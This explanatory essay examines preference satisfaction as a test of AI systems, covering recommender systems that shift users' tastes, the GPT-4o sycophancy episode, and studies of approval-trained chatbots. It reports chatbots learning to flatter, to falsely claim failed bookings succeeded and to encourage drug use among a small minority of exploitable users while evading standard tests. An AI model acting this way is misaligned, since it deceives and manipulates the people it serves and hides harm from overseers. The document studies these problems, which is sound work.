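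Another option is to update the list so that minds count from the moment they exist. The ten humans might then agree to create 1,000 minds because doing so looks neutral by their own preferences. The next day the list has 1,010 names, and if the minds want the humans' electricity, their 1,000 preferences outnumber the humans' 100. Shulman and Bostrom separate whether to create super-beneficiaries from how to treat them once they exist, and find that the reasons for favouring existing people lose their force on the second question. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that we therefore have reason not to create beings with stronger claims than ours.

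Ordinary egalitarian rules can have the same result. If a state used taxes to pay every mind the same basic income, a fast-growing digital population would drive the payment below what a human needs to live. If the state instead gave the money to whoever gained most from it, the same sum might keep a digital mind alive for a year but a human for only a day. Majority voting would also give digital minds control of the tax system once they outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom think we would change our laws if humans could copy themselves, perhaps by making anyone who creates copies share one vote with them. They think similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory.

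Shulman and Bostrom also suggest using the designer's power over wants to protect humans. People could create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold human rights and property, and that would build the same wish into their successors. A preference test with an updated list would then favour leaving humans alone. Most of us would object to engineering children to agree with us, but they note two differences. A programmer has no natural default to fall back on and has to give the mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have inclinations that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while a digital mind could be built without that conflict.

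These replies may show that making such minds is permissible, but the minds' approval is still not good evidence that the arrangement is fair, because their designer decided in advance what they would approve of. A designer with worse motives could create an equally sincere majority in favour of replacing us.

### People who exist only if we choose one way

Future humans raise a similar difficulty, although nobody designs them. Actions sometimes determine which preferences will exist, as well as whether existing ones are satisfied. *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998) includes a symposium on the moral problems this causes. Almost any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it will have changed who is alive. It also changes what those people grow up with, and therefore what they want.

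Suppose a country has to choose between building garden towns and building dense cities. Either way 100 children will be born, but not the same 100, and they would grow up loving whichever kind of place was built. To count future people's preferences alongside our own, we need to know who those people will be, and we can't know that until we have chosen.

- If we count only the garden children, gardens win, and if we count only the city children, cities win.
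- If we count both groups, we get a tie, and half the people who produced it will never exist.
- If we judge each plan by its own children, both plans do well. Should the city children happen to be slightly less fussy, cities win for that reason alone.

The 1,000 easily pleased minds outscored ten humans because each future was judged by its own inhabitants. Parfit's comparison between the party and *King Lear* was more reasonable, because the same man would have had either evening and could have been more glad of one than the other. The garden child and the city child would have been different people, so neither could have compared the two lives in that way.

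We could leave both groups out by counting only people who will exist whatever we decide, but that would also exclude almost everyone born more than a few generations from now. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a strict version of this view gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Most people born into a much hotter world in 2200 would never have existed if we had cut emissions, so their complaints about the heat wouldn't count.

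Dietz proposes a subtler rule, which ignores a desire only when judging the choice that would create it. In his example, a hypnotist can make a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnotist can't count satisfying that desire as a reason to create it. Once she wants the book, though, giving it to her benefits her, and a bystander who knows she is going to want it can benefit her by ordering it now. Under this rule, the maker of the 1,000 minds couldn't count their satisfaction as a reason to create them, but everyone would have reason to treat them well once they existed.

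The drawback is that a person's welfare then depends on who is judging it, and when. A bystander with no say in whether to create the 1,000 minds could correctly conclude that creating them had raised the total from 70 to 1,070, and their maker could conclude the same a day later. Dietz considers this a serious defect. It is worse for a test of whole futures than for advice to one person, because different judges would rank the same two futures differently.

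In practice, we rely on wants that almost any human will have. We can be fairly sure that whoever is alive in 2200 will want food, health and clean air. So if two policies lead to populations of about the same size, the one that provides these things for more people is probably better. This reasoning assumes that human biology will stay roughly the same under either policy. Someone designing digital minds can't reason this way, because their design determines whether those minds will want clean air at all.

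## A recommender system that changes its users' tastes

The designer of a digital mind can decide from the start what it will want. A recommender system, the software that picks which videos, posts or articles each user of a website sees, works with people who already have tastes, but it can change those tastes.

Developers usually train recommender systems to increase engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, and treat engagement as a sign that people are getting what they want. A short-sighted system recommends whatever the user is most likely to click on next. Developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to increase engagement over many visits instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually does more of whatever leads to a higher total score.

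What a user sees today can affect what she clicks on next month, so a system trained on the long-run total can raise its score by shifting its users towards tastes that are easier to serve, as Russell feared. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that some tastes might be easier to serve because a site may have much more content for them, or because people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Nobody has to intend the change, because if a sequence of videos happens to turn people into heavier users, training makes that sequence more common.

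### Ten days of news or clickbait

Suppose a site shows Nina one item a day for ten days. At first, she values a news story at 1 and a piece of clickbait at 0.4. After three days of clickbait, she acquires a taste for it and values each further piece at 1.6, but she still values a news story at 1.

| Preferences used to judge the ten days | News every day | Clickbait every day |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each day | 10 | (3 × 0.4) + (7 × 1.6) = 12.4 |
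| Her initial ones | 10 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Her final ones | 10 | 10 × 1.6 = 16 |

News scores 10 by every standard because her opinion of it never changes. Clickbait is much worse than news by her initial preferences and much better by her final ones. If a system that adds up her daily satisfaction shows her clickbait instead of news, it loses 0.6 on each of the first three days and gains 0.6 on each day after that. It breaks even on the sixth day, so it will choose clickbait if it plans at least seven days ahead.

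The example assumes that Nina really does come to value clickbait more. The preference test then favours clickbait if it counts what she wants at each moment or at the end, and news if it counts what she wanted at the start.

### A model with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of such cases. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of a program that acts step by step. They call their version a dynamic-reward Markov decision process and write it as

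M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in. In the example, the state records how much clickbait Nina has seen.
- Θ is the set of states that Nina herself can be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, which here are showing news and showing clickbait.
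- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world and Nina will be in states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given their present states and the system's action aₜ.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the value Nina gives to a step when she is in state θ.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Here each θ has its own, so the same piece of clickbait is worth 0.4 to Nina in one state and 1.6 in another. To choose the best policy (rule for choosing actions), a designer has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Nina's case is ambiguous because her initial preferences favour news and her later ones favour clickbait.

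In this model, a policy influences Nina if it makes her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy for that objective influences her.

Carroll and colleagues prove that planning further ahead can create this incentive. In one such case, there are two possible sets of preferences, no uncertainty, and one action that permanently changes the person's preferences. If her best possible long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than without it, a system that adds up her satisfaction at each moment will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Nina's best average is 1.6 after the change and 1 without it.

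### Eight objectives compared

The table shows the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare and what the system would choose for Nina under each, assuming that her tastes would stay the same if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the result | Choice for Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each step | Clickbait |
| Final reward | Her final ones, applied to every step | Clickbait |
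| Initial reward | Her initial ones, applied to every step | News |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | News |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | News |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | News |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
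| ParetoUD | Every set she could reach, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Depends on the value of inaction |

The real-time and final objectives give a system the most reason to change people. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob hates conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. Under the real-time objective, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first day and +100 on each later day, so a system would convert him if it planned at least three days ahead. The final objective doesn't count his displeasure on the first day, so a system would convert him even if it planned only one day ahead. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles the final objective.

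The system can't change a user's initial preferences, so they seem a safe standard for judging everything it does. This standard works for Nina, but if she had arrived already liking clickbait, the system would show her nothing else and would try to restore her taste for it if she lost interest. The standard can also lead someone away from the preferences it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. The system would urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, although each step would then be worth −10 to him.

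The natural shifts objective lets people's preferences develop only as far as they would have anyway. It doesn't help Derek, who would still long to be a poet if left alone. The privileged objective, which includes proposals like CEV, requires someone to decide which preferences are correct. A system could still satisfy those preferences by changing people so that they no longer hold them, as with Derek.

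Two objectives are much stricter. One, the constrained real-time objective, forbids any change in how people's preferences develop. A good article can change what a reader wants, so this objective rules out much of journalism as well as manipulation. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best option it allows is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability) to permit good influence. A policy qualifies if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The system then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. Their main worry is that only inaction may qualify.

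Nina's case suggests that the rule can also be too lenient. If she would have nothing to read without the system, inaction is worth 0. Ten days of clickbait then qualify, because they score 4 by her initial preferences and 16 by her later ones. If she would find news worth 0.7 a day on her own, inaction is worth 7 and ten days of clickbait no longer qualify. But five days of clickbait and five of news still qualify, because they score 7 by her initial preferences and 13 by her later ones, so the system could still give her the new taste. ParetoUD therefore protects people well only if they would do well without the system.

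### Preferences that depend on the choice

The same problem comes up when people make large decisions about their own lives. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher choosing between a job in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses, much as Parfit would be glad of whichever he chose, the party or *King Lear*. In another example, a single person would rather be married, but once married would rather be single.

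Bykvist shows that two plausible rules about preferences can contradict each other. The numbers from his abstract case fit the two careers if we suppose the philosopher would prefer Oxford either way.

| | How he regards the Oxford life | How he regards the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| If he lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If he lives in Sweden | 8 | 6 |

Positive numbers mean he likes a life, and negative numbers mean he dislikes it. He prefers Oxford wherever he lives, so Oxford seems better for him. But he would be indifferent to his life in Oxford and would like his life in Sweden, which makes Sweden seem better.

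Bykvist rejects the rule that one life is better for someone than another if he would prefer it whichever of the two he led. This rule can also rank three lives in a circle, as majority voting did when Ann, Bob and Cara voted on gardens, cities and wilderness. Bykvist would instead compare how much the man would like each life *while living it*, as Parfit does with his two evenings, and ignore what the man would think of a life he never led. That means comparing 0 with 6, so Sweden is better.

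Informed preferences don't always remove the conflict, because we can want an ideal to be met even if we later stop holding it, as with Zed's wish to be cremated. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. Nina may likewise want not to become someone who loves clickbait, even if she would no longer mind once she had.

Bykvist doesn't offer his rule for cases like Nina's. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, and says that his solution does not deal with conflicts over time or with the creation of new desires. If we applied the rule anyway, treating her ten days as a choice between two whole lives, we would compare 10 with 16 and choose clickbait, and her initial dislike of it wouldn't count. Bykvist also lets theorists exclude preferences that aren't autonomous, which would help Nina if we could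 say whether her new taste was autonomous.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew does address conflicts over time. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a decision together. The value of an option is

V = Σ p(o) × [α₁u₁(o) + α₂u₂(o) + …]

Here p(o) is how likely the person now thinks outcome o is if she takes that option, uᵢ(o) is how much self i values that outcome, and αᵢ is that self's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. She has to describe each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves cares about. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* argues for including both past and future selves, because a decision affects her future selves and her past selves may have made sacrifices that put her where she is now.

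Suppose Nina's later self has weight *w* and her initial self has weight 1 − *w*. Clickbait is then worth 4(1 − *w*) + 16*w*, or 4 + 12*w*, and beats news if *w* is above one half. If we weight each self by how long it lasts, *w* is 0.7 and clickbait is worth 12.4, the same as its real-time score. A system could then give the later self more weight by changing Nina's tastes sooner. Fixed weights would prevent this, but someone would have to choose them, and in Nina's case their choice would decide whether clickbait beats news. The calculation also assumes that her two selves measure value on the same scale.

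### Systems with less reason to influence people

A designer could try to remove the system's incentive to change people by stopping it from planning ahead. A system that looks only one step ahead can't learn to persuade people over several steps, and it won't accept a loss today to gain a more profitable user next week, so it would show Nina news.

But some kinds of influence bring the system immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which a user enjoys clickbait at first and then loses faith in the site. A system with a short planning period keeps showing it to her, while one that plans further ahead can account for her disillusionment. They report that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait. No single planning period removes every bad incentive, and a short one may also make the system less useful.

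A system with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. If Nina clicked on three pieces of clickbait out of boredom and came to like clickbait, a short-sighted system might keep showing it to her for that reason. Designers who care whether a system changes its users' tastes have to measure that change.

### Penalties for changing people

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a system would change people's preferences before a company releases it, and penalising changes that differ too much from those the researchers consider safe. Ideally, the safe changes would be the ones a person would undergo if she could see everything on the site and choose freely. As a practical substitute, the researchers use the changes that a feed of random items would produce, which they call natural preference shifts.

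The test used simulated users, because real people's preferences can't be observed directly. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle. At each step, the user saw a selection of items and was more likely to choose one that matched her taste. Her taste then shifted towards whatever would be convenient to like, given what she expected to see next. All the users started with tastes near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly in two other regions of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

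The researchers trained one system to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the long run. They also trained a long-run system with a penalty, which gave equal weight to users' current preferences, their initial ones and the ones they would have developed with a random feed. The table shows how well each system's choices scored over ten steps.

| System | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
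|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes away from where they started and concentrating them in one region. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose from its feed had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction but not as far. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to where they started and to where they would have ended up with a random feed.

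The penalised system's high total is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had trained it to maximise that total. They also call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that a company dependent on advertising would probably not consider slight.

Outside a simulation, designers would have to estimate preferences from behaviour, so the researchers trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories that contained only what users saw and chose. They then used this model in place of the simulated users to train new systems. The penalised system scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences and 15.15 by the model's estimates. The unpenalised system scored 3.36 by the true preferences and 7.17 by the estimates. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly, but they more than doubled the score of the system that changed people. Overestimating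 that score is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a company might release the system on the basis of the estimate.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system would manipulate people, and that real tastes may change in more complicated ways. The random feed also has a problem, because it reflects whatever is on the site. If 90% of the items were clickbait, there would be a 73% chance that the first three Nina saw were all clickbait, and her taste for clickbait would then count as natural.

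### Limits on preference change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence rather than try to eliminate it. They model a person's preferences in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They also separate the system's actions from the way designers present them, such as how a page frames the options. The system tries to improve people's well-being within five limits:

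- *Inner coherence.* It should not set a person's passing wants against her goals and values.
- *Reflective endorsement.* She should approve of what happened when she looks back at the end.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would be under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It should not add to the factual errors that shape what she wants.
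- *Empowerment.* When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Nina's case shows why no single limit is enough. Reflective endorsement uses her final preferences, so she could pass it with clickbait simply because she had come to love it. Bounded influence could stop this. If Δₜ is the gap between her preferences at step t and those she would have had under the baseline, the rule is

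Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

From the fourth day, Nina's valuation of clickbait is 1.2 higher than it would have been with news. Over the remaining seven days the total is 8.4, so any B below that rules out ten days of clickbait. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at each step. It therefore allows a sudden small change but forbids a large one, however gradual. A limit on speed would restrict how much the gap changes from one day to the next.

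The baseline matters as much as the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system for students with a human tutor, since a good tutor also changes what students care about. They grant that how a person would be without any intervention is a poor baseline in cases of addiction or violence, where the person may need help to change. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. Their own proposal avoids this by leaving designers to choose the baseline, the limits and how to measure preferences. The proposal is therefore a useful list of decisions, but someone still has to decide which changes are improvements.

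### Evidence from real platforms

In *Human Compatible*, Russell claimed that social media algorithms already change people to make them more predictable. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he argued, so an algorithm designed to maximize clicks will make its users more extreme. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this but asked for evidence that it was happening. One commenter offered the simpler explanation that people click on extreme content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, which may make them more extreme even if the change doesn't lead to more clicks.

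The two explanations predict different results if extreme videos stopped making people more predictable but still got just as many clicks. On Russell's account, an algorithm would tend to show them less, while on the simpler account it would show them as often as before. The distinction also affects the remedy, because removing the incentive to change people would do little if algorithms showed the videos only for the extra clicks.

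Experiments show that platforms affect what people do and how they feel. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment with 689,003 people, in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections read less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But giving up Facebook changes much more than a person's recommendations, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Neither experiment shows that an algorithm gave anyone a lasting new taste.

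A lasting change in users' behaviour may not mean that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment with a temporary campaign on a platform, part of a content moderation effort to promote social good. The campaign ended up making the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign stopped. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that users behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from this and changed the mix of content it showed them afterwards. They may have used the platform more because their feeds had changed, even if their tastes had not.

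To separate the two, researchers could give one group of people a recommender's feed and another group a different one for several months, then show everyone the same items. If the groups still made different choices, the difference would have to come from the people. zdgroff suggested a similar experiment, but noted that it wouldn't show whether people had acquired new tastes or new information. A person who has discovered a good history channel may watch more history without caring more about the past.

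In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. The 2026 experiment is good evidence that a recommender can make a short-lived change in behaviour last, but it doesn't measure how common such manipulation is in practice. The case for worrying about lasting changes in taste still rests mainly on the incentives and simulations.

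### Education and manipulation

Nina's scores could stay the same if the items were pop songs and string quartets instead of news and clickbait. Quartets bore her at first, but after three evenings she starts to follow them, and from then on she enjoys them more than pop. Most people would call this a musical education. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing only the story in their own examples can make the same influence seem desirable or undesirable, so the mathematics may not be enough to determine which objective is right.

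Her approval afterwards doesn't settle the question either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which are small changes in how people see their options, and ask whether people are better off as judged by themselves. Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves* describes a hypothetical government that nudges someone into adopting a child. He approves afterwards, but only because he has come to value bringing up that child. A nudge should help people pursue the ends they already have, and this one gave him a new end. Pettigrew looks for a better test in his weighted average of past, present and future selves.

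Judging by what people wanted beforehand has the opposite fault, because it can count against worthwhile changes in taste. A teenager who finds string quartets dull may see no reason to learn to like them, and much of education gives people interests they couldn't have asked for.

It makes more sense to look at how the change comes about. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, while education informs it. A music teacher can tell Nina that the aim is to change her taste, point out how the cello answers the violin, and let her hear it for herself. A headline that promises a secret the article doesn't reveal works by misleading her. Being open about the aim isn't enough, since an advertising jingle can stick in the mind of someone who knows what it is for. It also matters whether Nina can easily stop, and whether she would keep the new taste if she learned more about it and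 the alternatives. Kanwal and Tran's rules about factual errors and keeping options open cover part of this.

A score based on preference satisfaction leaves all of this out, because it records what people want and whether they get it, but not how they came to want it. A defender of the preference test could count Nina's wish, if she has one, that websites not alter her tastes for their own benefit. But a system that can change what she likes to read may also be able to change how much she minds such changes. Her wish protects her only if we go by what she wanted before the system influenced her, and she may never have thought about the matter before then.

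## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Recommender systems usually infer what people want from clicks and viewing time, but chatbot developers can ask users. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and developers can use the ratings in training to make well-liked replies more common. Although a thumbs up comes directly from the user, it records only how she felt about one reply, usually before she had done anything with it, so it is weaker evidence for the preference test than it looks.

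Suppose Priya shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a bakery. The plan has a serious flaw, but the chatbot calls it brilliant and she gives it a thumbs up. A critic might claim any of three things about her:

- *Her approval diverged from her benefit.* She liked the praise, but criticism would have helped her more.
- *Her beliefs or choices shifted.* She became more confident in the plan and resigned.
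- *Her underlying preferences changed durably.* After a year of praise she no longer wants criticism from anyone, even if she gives up the chatbot.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If Priya was going to resign anyway, the praise did her no good, but it didn't change her decision. If she resigned because she expected the bakery to make money, she may still want exactly what she wanted before. There is now good evidence that chatbots can cause the first two effects, but hardly any evidence about the third.

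### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

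OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score qualities such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

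An invented example shows how training can produce a flattering model without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.66. If approval has 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,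 a process that took about a day.

The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of rating that had helped cause the fault. It could hardly have caught the fault, because a model trained to earn those ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

The episode is weaker evidence that approval diverges from benefit. OpenAI published no measurement of harm to users, and the feedback that led it to withdraw the update came partly from users. A defender of the preference test can say that people disliked the flattery once they had seen enough of it, so the early ratings were a poor record of what they wanted.

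OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, takes a similar view. It attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in it OpenAI promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that people tire of, but not flattery they come to depend on. A system that aims at long-term satisfaction may also have more reason to change what satisfies people, as the recommender did with Nina's taste for clickbait.

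OpenAI's other remedy was to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good. This is sensible, but it lets the company's view of how a chatbot should behave override what users say they like.

### Training on simulated users

Researchers had already produced much worse behaviour in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each of four settings, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. Training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the new version then talked to more users.

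| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
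| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These users were "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by doing harmful things. Few real people in therapy would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers also ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users were gameable. The chatbot learned to identify those users from hints about their character and encourage them to take drugs, while giving everyone else proper advice.

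Training on users' approval rewards a chatbot for treating users differently according to what they approve of. If 98 users in 100 reward good advice and 2 reward encouragement, a chatbot gets 98 thumbs up by giving everyone good advice and 2 by encouraging everyone. It can get all 100 if it can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards.

Harm to so few people is also hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. The harm didn't show up on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity either, where the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training.

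The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned a subtler tactic, asking users whether they really wanted to travel instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

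Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training on exploitable ratings can do, but not how often real people give such ratings. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and a simulated user has no tastes that could change over a year.

The GPT-4o episode later showed a milder version of the problem with real users, although OpenAI reported no sign that the model had singled out vulnerable people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, for example by telling her what to do. For each prompt they collected 32 replies, used the preference model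 to choose the best reply from samples of increasing size, and checked whether the replies chosen from larger samples took over the user's judgment more often.

They found little change in either direction. The preference model didn't give the chatbot the strong incentive that Williams and colleagues had built into their simulation, but it didn't discourage such replies either. This is only modestly reassuring, because the prompts were artificial and the automatic grading was noisy.

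### A week of conversations with Claude

In the main part of their study, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for disempowerment, which in their sense happens when a person's beliefs become less accurate, her value judgments stop being authentically her own, or her actions stop matching her values. They could seldom tell from a transcript whether any of this had happened, so they mostly measured how likely a conversation was to cause it.

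To protect users' privacy, the study used language models instead of people to read the conversations. One model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

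| Type of risk | A severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

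Some users had apparently confronted people or ended relationships because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others had apparently sent messages it had drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

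Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types got more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user's value judgments or actions had actually become distorted, but they stayed above average when the user had taken on false beliefs.

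The lower ratings came from different conversations, so nobody rated the same advice twice. They therefore don't show that people changed their minds after acting, though Anthropic's description of them as a reversal could suggest this. The researchers also often identified these conversations by the user's expressions of regret, and users who say they regret taking the advice are bound to give fewer thumbs up. The comparison shows that some people regret what a chatbot helped them do, but it doesn't measure how many were pleased at first and regretted it later.

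The result about false beliefs is more worrying for anyone who uses approval as a measure. Some of these users lost money or damaged relationships and were still satisfied, so later ratings would not have exposed the problem. A test based on informed preferences would discount these ratings, but nobody can tell from a thumbs up which ones to discount.

Other cases are harder to judge. Most users with a severe risk had asked for what they got, with questions like "what should I do?", and Sharma and colleagues grant that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If Priya really prefers to have someone else write her difficult messages, a chatbot that writes them passes the preference test, as does Leo's assistant when it arranges another day of games.

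Quarrels are a clearer test because they involve someone besides the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot and people who used a less agreeable one. The first group rated the chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. The study measured what people intended to do, and an unrepaired quarrel isn't always a loss. But the other person in the quarrel can't rate the chatbot's replies, and the preference test would normally include that person's preferences too.

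Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. One of them, by Luettgau and co-authors, found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice. The lack of a measurable benefit doesn't imply harm, but it is another reason not to treat people's willingness to use a chatbot as proof that it helps them. There is now good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to benefit, especially in personal matters, but it is much less certain how often the two diverge.

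### How far one conversation can move people

Persuasion trials give stronger evidence about changes in belief, because they assign people at random and compare them with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

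The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to international debating champions, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
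| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

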